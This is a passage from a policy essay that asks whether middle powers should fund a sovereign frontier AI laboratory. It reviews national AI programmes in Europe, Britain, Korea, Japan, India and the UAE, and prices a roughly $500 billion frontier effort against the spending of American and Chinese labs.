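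Singh and Sengupta (2025) put this reply in mathematical form in *Sovereign AI*. They score a country's sovereignty as a weighted sum of data, computing, control of models, and "normative alignment", which means building in local languages and values. Each of the four rises with spending, but with diminishing returns, along a curve of the form 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a measures how well the country uses it. A government with a fixed budget should therefore divide its money so that an extra pound would raise the score equally whichever of the four it went to. A country that cares mostly about language would spend on language, and very little of that work requires a frontier model.

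Partly funding a frontier model is probably not worthwhile, because of how the benefit grows with spending. Leicht argues that half the money buys nothing of strategic value, since the benefit arrives only when the model reaches the frontier. If so, a government should either pay the full price or spend nothing on the frontier, and spreading the budget evenly would be the worst choice.

The last of these gains is bargaining power, since a country with a decent model of its own can refuse a bad offer from an American supplier. *Against Comparative Advantage* defends sovereign models partly on this ground and partly by analogy with South Korean steel, which shows that a country can create an advantage it does not yet have. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, and the US Export-Import Bank declined to lend to the Pohang Iron and Steel Company.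 By 1981 the World Bank was calling the company the world's most efficient steel producer.

The analogy is limited because South Korea was growing faster than its rivals and had years to catch up. Leicht points out that many middle powers now have ageing populations and face rivals who are accelerating. *Against Comparative Advantage* itself recommends that sovereign laboratories improve the best open models instead of competing at the frontier. Such a fallback gives a country some leverage at far lower cost, even if it is a little behind.

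### The case for buying the best models and using them well

One argument against owning a frontier model is that a model creates little value until someone combines it with factories, skilled workers, expert knowledge, suppliers and customers. Forethought argues that the owners of these things may capture most of the gains, since the producers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small share. Most of the world's factories and customers are outside the United States, so most of the gains could be too. Forethought advises middle powers against building frontier models even though it expects American AI to threaten every other country's economic position.

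*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) urges middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. AI is usually compared to electricity in this respect. No country has become rich without abundant electricity, but many rich countries buy their turbines from abroad.

Competition between suppliers strengthens the case for buying access to frontier models instead of owning one. In November three American companies were within five points of each other on the Intelligence Index, and if their products remain similar they will have to cut prices. That would help buyers and hurt the owner of the fourth-best laboratory. Leicht also estimates that a finished frontier model would help its owners for only about three months before they needed a better one, so governments would have to keep paying for new models to keep the benefit.

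Leicht told a Washington panel in May that American investors readily make very large, speculative bets on AI, while European projects rely on public money and more cautious backers (Broadband Breakfast, *Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which had got close to the frontier, now rents computing power to Anthropic. If investors willing to take such risks see no profit in being second-best, taxpayers should ask why their government expects to do better. The United States Studies Centre compares the likely result to the steel industry, with governments supporting national producers and the world supplied with more AI models than it can profitably use.

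Supporters reply that investors ignore benefits they can't sell, such as security against a cut-off, and that no one expects an air force to make a profit. Leicht suggests treating the laboratory as an expensive defence contractor that might one day become a commercial success. That is a reasonable way to think about the cost, but supporters who accept it can no longer claim that the project would pay for itself, and the laboratory would have to compete with submarines and air defence for the same money.

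The laboratory could also do harm if it survived. Ministers who had spent billions on a national model would be tempted to make hospitals, schools and firms use it, even if the alternatives were better. Leicht describes a similar problem in France, where civil servants struggle with a home-grown substitute for Zoom before giving up and telephoning. Requiring an inferior AI model in the same way would handicap the industries the laboratory was supposed to protect. Failure would also be slow and hard to admit. A government that heard encouraging reports from its laboratory every few months could put off negotiating for access to American models until it had little left to offer.

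Adoption relies on continued access, and each hospital or factory that a country rebuilds around an American model gives Washington more to threaten. Caffarra warns that tying European industry to American laboratories would deepen their hold over it. But Forethought argues that the more a country uses American models, the more revenue the companies would lose by cutting it off. This gives the companies a reason to resist a cut-off, though not the power to prevent one, and it protects a large market such as the EU much better than a small one.

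## What have governments outside the United States and China funded so far?

Several governments have started funding their own AI. Most of the money goes to supercomputers, start-ups and university research, and a smaller share to national models. No model from these programmes has matched the best American models of its time. But no government has yet given a laboratory anything close to the resources of the leading ones, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem about what a well-funded attempt could achieve.

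### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, with the European Commission's support. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes it as a pool of public computing capacity and private investment for a new research laboratory. According to Libnanews, the founders want to fund research that needs more resources than a university team has but is too far from becoming a product to attract most investors.

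The plan involves two new bodies, neither of which exists yet. The governments will set up a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form that lets EU countries run digital projects together, and put computing time into it. The consortium will then be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the director, the first research themes and the rules for sharing out public resources. The governments would therefore own the laboratory indirectly and researchers would run it, but it is not yet clear how well this would protect the researchers from interference by ministers.

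The Élysée values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Much of this is not money, although Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it "initial funding". Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in a mixture of cash, computing time and help from engineers. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole pledge to the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The founders have not said how much each company will give or how much cash the laboratory will receive, which matters because it can't pay salaries with computing time.

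European AI announcements have a history of overstating new funding. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, breaks down the €200 billion that the European Commission's president announced in February 2025. The Commission's €50 billion came from existing programmes, probably with some money from member states. The other €150 billion was a conditional five-year pledge by private investors, who may have planned to spend much of it in Europe anyway.

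The seven countries are also considering giving EFAI 100 million accelerator-hours a year on public machines for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running non-stop. The largest of the EU's "AI factories", its public supercomputing centres for AI, have around 25,000 advanced processors each, according to the Publications Office of the EU, so EFAI would get the equivalent of a bit less than half of one such centre. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, the computing time would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years. That is more than the private partners have promised, so the headline figure probably leaves out most of the value of this computing time.

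These hours would also be less useful than 11,400 chips in one building, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them and can't easily use spare hours on machines in several countries. The founders have not said which sites will provide the time, or whether the laboratory can use enough chips at once for its biggest experiments.

EFAI's proposed themes are new learning methods, simulation, tools to speed up science, and models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action. It doesn't aim to build a rival to Claude or ChatGPT. This is a bet that new methods will matter more than scale. If it succeeds, Europe could gain far more than it would from a copy of an American model, but that could take many years. In the meantime, EFAI would do little for a hospital or an army that had lost access to American models.

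The laboratory has no model yet to compare with the frontier. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, when the founders also plan to name more contributors. Before then they have to choose a director, set up the two bodies and reserve the computing time. They also have to decide the terms on which the laboratory will publish its results, since they have promised both open science and new companies.

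### Europe's other programmes

Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, reports that the European Commission separately chose a consortium called EUROPA in June to build an open, general-purpose model. The consortium is led by the Italian company Domyn, and its model will have more than 400 billion parameters and cover all 24 official EU languages. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it would show that Europe "can match the best".

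The prize is much smaller than that ambition. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that EUROPA won up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputer network, for one year. Even if the network had 100,000 accelerators, EUROPA would get at most 2,500. The number of parameters is not much reassurance either, because Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion and still scores far below the leading models. EUROPA also has obligations that no American competitor has, including covering every official EU language.

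Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is running a €125 million contest called Next Frontier AI. Over two years, up to ten teams will get as much as €3 million each, then up to six will get €8 million each, and finally up to three will get €15.5 million each. Jano Costard, who runs the contest, told Euronews that the money was only a first step towards attracting billions from private investors (Calea Europeană's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*). He also said that Europe cannot compete with today's Anthropic and must find new paradigms, according to Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi*. Nineteen EU countries have also signed up to a joint project on industrial AI, coordinated by Germany. It aims to build a shared network of services and specialised models more than a single European competitor to ChatGPT (Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi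 UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*).

By far the largest sum is for data centres. The EU and its member states are offering up to €10 billion for as many as seven "gigafactories". According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU will provide up to €500 million for each of the four smaller ones and up to €1 billion for each of the three larger ones. Participating countries must match this total of up to €5 billion. The smaller sites will have 25,000 to 75,000 chips and the larger ones 40,000 to 100,000 (E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*). A frontier laboratory could use that many chips, but companies, universities and public authorities will share the gigafactories, and the EU does not plan to reserve one for a single developer.

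### Britain's laboratories and its sovereign fund

Britain first planned to spend £40 million on one new laboratory for fundamental AI research. In June 2026 the government instead announced two laboratories, which would share up to £60 million over six years and get access to computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* presents this as going further than the original plan, but an equal split would give each laboratory at most £30 million, or £5 million a year, compared with the £40 million planned for the single laboratory.

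University College London leads SOFAIR, a laboratory that will work on open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware. Oxford leads BOLD, a laboratory that will look for more efficient ways for AI systems to learn. Neither aims to build a frontier model. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, said that the UK cannot win by trying to outspend the largest companies on data and computing.

Britain's main programme is the £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which opened in April. Like a venture capital firm, it buys shares in young British AI companies, but it also offers things only a government can, such as visa decisions within one working day. The fund says it usually invests £1 million to £10 million and wants new kinds of model that don't need the budgets of the largest technology companies. A start-up can also get up to a million accelerator-hours on public supercomputers, equivalent to 114 chips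 running for a year.

The fund's first investment was in Callosum, which makes software to help different kinds of chip work together. Six other start-ups got computing time, and most of them work on biology, infrastructure or other specialised problems (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*). Of the six, Cosine, a London company that makes coding agents, is the closest to building a national model. IT Brief UK's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026) reports that the government gave it 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and took an option to invest in its next funding round.

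Cosine is using those hours to train Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. It wants the model to be ready by the end of 2026 and to run entirely on customers' own machines, including those without internet access. Isambard-AI has 5,448 accelerators, so Cosine's whole allowance would occupy the full machine for less than four days. Cosine plans to use about a third of the allowance on software engineering and the rest on jobs such as testing cyber defences, investigating money-laundering alerts and coordinating clinical trials.

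It is also unclear how much of the model will be new. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) says that Cosine will not adapt an existing open-source model. But Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) describes taking a "known-good" design, enlarging it and applying "continual pre-training", which usually means further training of an existing model. Cosine may be starting from its own model, but if it is starting from someone else's, Lumen Sovereign belongs in the same category as Taiwan's and Singapore's tuned models.

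BAE Systems, BT, Lloyds and about ten other large British organisations have signed memoranda to help design Lumen Sovereign. The memoranda show real interest from defence companies and banks, but they are not orders. Cosine, BT and several other companies have since asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, guaranteed purchases and co-investment, which is 40 times the size of the fund (ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Most of these companies would benefit from the spending, but even they want much of it to go to data centres, power and networks, and model development is only one of the items they list.

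### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has run the most direct contest to build national models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, from Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, for a programme worth about 530 billion won ($390 million). The support came mainly as chips, data and help with hiring, and each team could expect between several hundred and about a thousand advanced accelerators. The companies own their models. The ministry regularly judges the teams and drops the weaker ones.

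The ministry's goal was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. It required teams to train their models from scratch, and in January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's biggest internet company, because its model reused parts of Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry then admitted a small start-up, Motif, to the contest.

In late August, Motif scored about 75% as high as the leader on the Intelligence Index. The index is a rough measure, so we can't tell from the score how close Motif came to the ministry's target, but it is a good result for a small company with at most about a thousand government chips.

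Japan began with smaller grants to many more developers. Since 2024 its economy ministry has paid for computing time for companies and universities through its GENIAC programme. Recipients have included Sakana AI and Preferred Networks. Many of the models developed under the programme are for Japanese or for particular industries. The recipients own the results, and none of their models ranked above Mistral's on the index this October.

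In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much larger government plan to give about ¥1 trillion, or more than $6 billion, over five years to a new company that SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others would set up. The company would build a model with about a trillion parameters, partly to control robots. Of the public programmes described here, this plan comes closest to concentrating funding on one developer, but it is too recent to have produced results that can be compared with frontier models.

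### India and the United Arab Emirates

India approved a national AI programme in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, a large part of which goes to subsidised computing. In 2025 it chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national model for Indian languages. Sarvam got 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for about six months, which is roughly 18 million accelerator-hours, or 36 times Cosine's allowance. The government's subsidy for this computing was only about $12 million.

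Sarvam, a private company, released a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026 and said it beat DeepSeek's R1 on several tests. R1, a Chinese open model, was then a year old and had never been clearly ahead of the best American models, so by Sarvam's own comparison its model was at least a year behind the frontier. That is respectable for a company with its budget, whose main interest is speech and Indian languages.

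Of the countries covered here, only the United Arab Emirates has had a government that directly owned the developer of a large general-purpose model. Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute trained the model on rented Amazon machines, using up to 4,096 chips at a time and about 7 million chip-hours in total. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the model, placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test. GPT-4 was then six months old. Falcon was the strongest open model available at the time, and the institute that built it was relatively new.

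The United Arab Emirates pledged another $300 million in 2024 to support open-source AI around Falcon, but its Technology Innovation Institute turned to much smaller models than its earlier ones. The largest in its Falcon-H1 family of 2025 has 34 billion parameters. Meanwhile, the country negotiated for access to American chips and models. The institute may have found the next generation of large models too expensive, or the government may have preferred the American offer.

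### Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The best-known developers in Europe and Canada are private companies that have had some state help. The French company Mistral was worth $13.7 billion by early 2026, and in February it borrowed $830 million, backed by 13,800 Nvidia chips in a new data centre near Paris, according to aicentral. Private investors have supplied most of its capital. The most important of them is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips. The French state has helped in smaller ways. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, owns some shares, and its armed forces are a customer.

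At the Paris summit in December, Mistral and ASML agreed to build European computing capacity for advanced models, one of several projects that eight large companies proposed (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)). The European Commission is planning a fund that could buy shares in AI and chip companies, which might make governments more important investors in firms like Mistral.

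In December 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere a larger direct contribution of up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. But Cohere has not tried to match the leading labs' general-purpose models.

Aleph Alpha was supposed to be Germany's rival to OpenAI. In late 2023 it announced more than $500 million from a group of German investors that included the Schwarz group, which now backs part of EFAI's pledge. Much of that sum turned out to be research funding and promised purchases, and only a minority was ordinary investment. In 2024 the company stopped trying to compete on large language models and concentrated on software that helps customers use them. Cohere bought it in April 2026. aicentral argues that private investors always have a reason to sell, even when a government hopes for sovereignty.

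### Which results are evidence about a full attempt?

| Effort | Support or capital | Accelerators | Owner | Best model against the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | €800m private pledge, partly in kind; public computing under study | About 11,400 full-time, if approved | Seven states, through a consortium | None yet |
| Lumen Sovereign, UK | Free computing time | Equal to 57 for a year | Cosine | Planned for late 2026 |
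| South Korea's contest | About $390m, public | Up to about 1,000 a team | Private companies | 47 against 63, August 2026 |
| Japan's GENIAC | Grants for computing | Varies | Companies and universities | Below Mistral's, October 2026 |
| Sarvam, India | About $12m subsidy | 4,096 for six months | Private | At least a year behind, February 2026 |
| Falcon 180B, UAE | Undisclosed, public | Up to 4,096 | Abu Dhabi government | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, September 2023 |
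| Mistral | Mostly private | 13,800 in one data centre | Private, with a small state share | 26 against 65, November 2026 |
| Cohere | Mostly private, plus up to C$240m public | Undisclosed | Private | Below Mistral's, October 2026 |

A developer's failure to reach the frontier is evidence about a full attempt only if the developer had a real chance. Cosine has the equivalent of 57 chips for a year and Sarvam had 4,096 for half a year, while the leaders use tens of thousands in a single run and many more for experiments. Sarvam's scores therefore don't show that a government with a hundred times the money would fail. EFAI and the British university laboratories are not evidence about a full attempt either, because they are attempting something else. Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* pointed out that even the £6 billion of investment in AI infrastructure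 that Britain celebrated in June looked tiny beside the roughly $700 billion that four American companies were expected to spend this year.

The Korean and Emirati results are better evidence and fairly encouraging. Both countries found people who could train a competitive general-purpose model with a few thousand chips or fewer, which weakens the claim that the skill exists only in California and China. That doesn't mean the same people could lead. A follower can copy published designs that work and avoid experiments that failed, but a laboratory at the frontier has to run those experiments itself.

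Falcon is also the only example of a state-owned developer getting near the frontier and then having to decide whether to pay for later models. The Emirati government had more money than most and still chose a different course. One case can't show that other governments would do the same, but supporters of a national laboratory should explain why the government would keep funding it after the first model.

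Mistral is the closest thing to a well-resourced attempt, with good researchers, patient investors and thousands of its own chips. Its record is discouraging. Large 4's first score in October was about 72% of a recent leader's, no better than Motif's in August, which took far fewer resources. On the rebuilt index Mistral's share fell to 40%, though Motif's might have fallen too. A few billion dollars and a trillion parameters did not bring Mistral close to the leaders. Sceptics can reasonably cite this as evidence against funding a lab on a middling budget. Supporters can reply that Mistral still has a small fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic spends, and that a company that must please its customers in France can't put everything into the next model.

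Governments tend to spread their AI money across several projects, and a bigger budget might not change that. Britain turned one laboratory into two with less money each, Germany is starting with ten teams, and the EU wants seven gigafactories. Spreading money makes sense for research, where nobody knows which idea will work, and for regional politics, but it is a bad way to reach the frontier, where a project needs most of its resources in one place. The EUROPA contest is the exception because it has a single winner, although the EU then required the winner to cover 24 languages.

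Governments are also slow to build. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 and took applications until November 2026. It expects to choose the winners early in 2027, with construction starting later that year and the sites opening within 18 months, in 2028 or 2029. EuroHPC's new LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland, which cost nearly $450 million, will start operating in the second half of 2027 (РБК-Україна's *ШІ-суперкомп'ютер за 450 млн доларів*). In 2024, by contrast, xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. Britain moved faster with Cosine, but the sum was small and the machine already existed, and no government in this group has yet shown that it can do the same with billions.

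## What would it cost to reach the frontier and stay there?

The most detailed public estimate of the cost of reaching the frontier, from Leicht's *The Moonshot*, is about $500 billion over four years. That is more than 30 times the £11 billion that Labour for the Long Term proposed for BritGPT in 2023, and it assumes that a coalition of democracies shares the cost. Staying at the frontier would then take tens of billions of dollars a year.

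### The $500 billion budget

Leicht puts a price on each part of the project in turn, and together the prices make up this budget:

| Item | Cost, $bn | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | 3 million accelerators of Nvidia's Blackwell class, with sites drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political package | 80 | Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions, compensation for people who lose out |
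| Staff | 65 | Pay for about 3,200 people, and for the shares they give up by leaving American companies |
| Rented computing | 25 | Public supercomputers and commercial rentals until the new sites open |
| Existing firms | 25 | About half of the middle powers' AI sector |
| Energy and grid | 13 | $3bn of electricity, $10bn of power stations and grid improvements |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 | Access for the first 18 months |
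| **Total** | **486–511** | |

Leicht calls the total an informed guess. He claims no expertise on chips and data centres and warns that those numbers might be off by a lot, though probably not by an order of magnitude. He describes the staff figure as speculation. The $80 billion is a rough estimate of what it would take to buy off public opposition, which he considers the biggest uncertainty and impossible to plan for in detail. But the chip line matters most to the total, because an error of a third there would move it by almost $100 billion, more than any other item in the table.

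Leicht's figures of $275–300 billion for three million chips come to $92,000–100,000 a chip, including its share of the servers, cabling, cooling, buildings and power equipment. They also come to $50–55 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt American site at $38 billion. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

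Anthropic's recent deals provide a check against real prices. Investors have lent $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of Google's chips for the company, and another $15.2 billion to construct buildings for 1.43 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Together, chips and buildings come to roughly $45 billion a gigawatt. Leicht expects the project to pay between 10% and 45% more than an American company would, because it would have little experience and would be buying in a crowded market. That seems a sensible allowance, provided the US government permits the chip sales.

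Some of the smaller items look low. Leicht priced the rented computing when Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. At that rate, $25 billion would last 20 months, slightly less than the roughly two years it takes to build a gigawatt-scale site, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). At that rate, the money would last eight months. A coalition could rent fewer chips for longer, but its researchers would then start with much less computing than their rivals.

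The $3 billion for electricity is also too low. At the American prices and running hours in Epoch AI's cost model, electricity for 5–6 gigawatts of chips would cost $3–3.5 billion a year, and Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial prices at about double the American ones. The full set of chips would run for only part of the four years, so the shortfall is probably no more than about $10 billion. Finding the power may be harder than paying for it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Even 5–6 gigawatts would be 15–18% of Britain's capacity, though Leicht would spread the sites across several countries.

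Leicht hopes existing firms can be bought at close to their current valuations. Buying Mistral at its valuation early this year would use up more than half of the $25 billion, and its owners could ask for more once they knew several governments needed the company. The estimate for the political package may be too high, because some governments were already considering parts of it, such as cheaper electricity for industry.

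### How the sum compares

The project would spend about $125 billion a year on average. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. The project looks extravagant by comparison mainly because it would buy its machines outright, while the two companies rent most of theirs and pay over many years.

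Long-term commitments are a fairer comparison. Anthropic has signed up for $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI told investors in February that its computing would cost about $600 billion, then raised the figure to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Leicht guessed that the project would need about as much computing as one major American laboratory had on order in June, and allowed $300–325 billion for buying and renting it, which now looks a bit low.

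The same is true of the amount of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. The project would have only that much after four years. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 was in the low double digits of gigawatts.

Leicht answers that the project would have few customers to serve and could use nearly all its chips for research. That would help, but perhaps not enough. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so 60% went to research. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and divides them in the same way, it will have about seven for research, more than the project would have in total.

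Whether $500 billion is affordable depends on how many countries share it. Britain's annual national income is roughly $4 trillion, so paying alone would take about 3% of it a year for four years, which is more than Britain spends on its armed forces. The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht thinks are the most likely members, have a combined income of roughly $25 trillion, so the project would take 0.5% of it a year over the same period. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall below 0.4%.

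Governments have found money on this scale before. Leicht compares the sum to Germany's special debt packages, the largest of which is a €500 billion infrastructure fund. Germany is spreading that fund over twelve years, however, and will get railways and bridges for it. In the June interview with Reed, Leicht doubted that any treasury would be happy to fund its share of the project. It has no business case and no clear way to repay the money, and American pressure or a shift in domestic opinion could end it before it is finished.

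Leicht also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it at $600 billion already. This estimate is hard to check because the working behind it is unpublished, but a rough calculation suggests it is low. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so a fixed amount of computing gets about a third cheaper each year. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's probably faster. A newcomer that waited a year would have to spend about 2.7 times as much to match them (4 divided by 1.49), which would raise the cost of chips alone from $275 billion to about $740 billion.

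Leicht's increase of $200 billion a year therefore makes sense only if the leaders' growth slows soon, which it may. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share has been rising. Once they use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

### Why Chinese companies spend so much less

The obvious objection to a price of $500 billion is that Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets. They trail the best American models by about seven months on Epoch AI's measure, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI sets these beside press reports of Anthropic's finances (in millions of dollars):

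| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 27 | 53 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 312 | 314 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 183 | 142 |
| Computing for customers | 2,700 | 9 | 38 |
| Staff | 2,900, with other costs | 72 | 48 |

Z.ai was spending at an annual rate of about $620 million and MiniMax about $420 million. Anthropic was spending 16 times as much as Z.ai and 23 times as much as MiniMax. Moonshot makes the best Chinese model, but Z.ai and MiniMax show that a few hundred million dollars a year can pay for a serious developer.

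Following is cheaper than leading partly because the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better methods halve the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. With better chips included, matching a model costs about 43% of the original price after seven months and 24% after a year. A determined state can therefore always match last year's model. But on these figures a seven-month lag should cut costs by a bit more than half, far less than a factor of 16.

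The rest probably has several causes. Chinese companies have far fewer paying customers to serve. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. As followers, they also need fewer experiments. Construction is also cheaper in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding chips, which are less efficient in China because of American export controls. A European follower would also save on experiments, but not on construction.

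The best-known Chinese cost figures are much lower than any of these, but they are misleading. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, which is 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. That figure excludes salaries and, as the company said, earlier research and experiments. Leicht adds two costs that have grown since 2025: the computing used by a laboratory's own coding agents, and the training a model gets after pre-training. Z.ai's accounts give a better idea of what a Chinese developer spends. They show $183 million for research computing in six months.

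Distillation may explain some of the remaining difference. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials had argued in talks in July, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these people have an interest in the answer, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

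The dispute over distillation affects how much a middle power would need to spend. If the Chinese companies' progress came mostly from distillation, the American laboratories in effect paid part of those companies' development costs, and an ally could not count on the same help. A laboratory owned by friendly governments could hardly break its suppliers' terms on a large scale and then ask Washington for chips. It also couldn't distil a model that the Americans kept to themselves, which is the situation the project is supposed to guard against. If distillation contributed little, good engineering explains the progress, and a middle power could reasonably hope to stay some distance behind the frontier for perhaps a billion dollars a year.

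The Chinese record shows what it costs to stay some months behind the frontier. It is little guide to the cost of leading, because no Chinese company has led. Following is also financially difficult. BOFIT describes the profitability of China's AI industry as weak, since companies that give their models away are largely relying on future revenue.

### What it costs to stay

The cost of training a frontier model has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database, shows slower growth, with costs roughly doubling each year. The most expensive known run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. The database covers only some models, so the true rate could be higher. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 and cite projections of up to $3 billion.

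Even a $3 billion training run would be less than 1% of Leicht's budget. Most of the money goes on machines and people, and these costs continue after the first model is finished. Epoch AI's cost model spreads the price of a data centre over its working life and adds running costs, giving about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the project's 5–6 gigawatts would cost $43–51 billion a year. If the chips became obsolete after only three years, the figure would be $65–78 billion.

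Paying staff at the rates in Leicht's budget, without the one-off payments for lost shares, would add about $14 billion a year. The laboratory would therefore need $56–65 billion a year, at American prices, to keep the same machines and people, with no money for growth. That is about 0.25% of the combined income of the EU, Canada and Australia, for as long as they wanted to compete at the frontier.

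Very few companies earn that much from AI. Anthropic just about does, with revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 ($68 billion at an annual rate) and an operating loss of $567 million (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI fell short in the same quarter, with revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, although it expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026).

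Even Anthropic has to keep growing fast. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that the company cannot cancel about 70% of its $630 billion in computing contracts, so it must pay for that share regardless of demand. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its spending commitments.

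xAI and Meta show that money and chips are not enough. xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, but this year it rented the whole of its first Colossus data centre to Anthropic. It is still expanding the second one, so it has not given up. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, though it used much of this to choose posts and advertisements. It also offered leading researchers enormous pay. Yet its Muse Ember, admittedly a low-priced model, scored little more than half as much as the leader on the Intelligence Index in November.

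These companies had experienced managers and ready-made data centres, and they did not need several governments to agree. A newcomer with the same money should expect worse odds. xAI's experience is more encouraging about what a failed project might recover, since SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is worth about $37 billion a year. If the laboratory failed while chips were still scarce, the coalition could rent out its computing capacity.

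### Revenue and subsidy after launch

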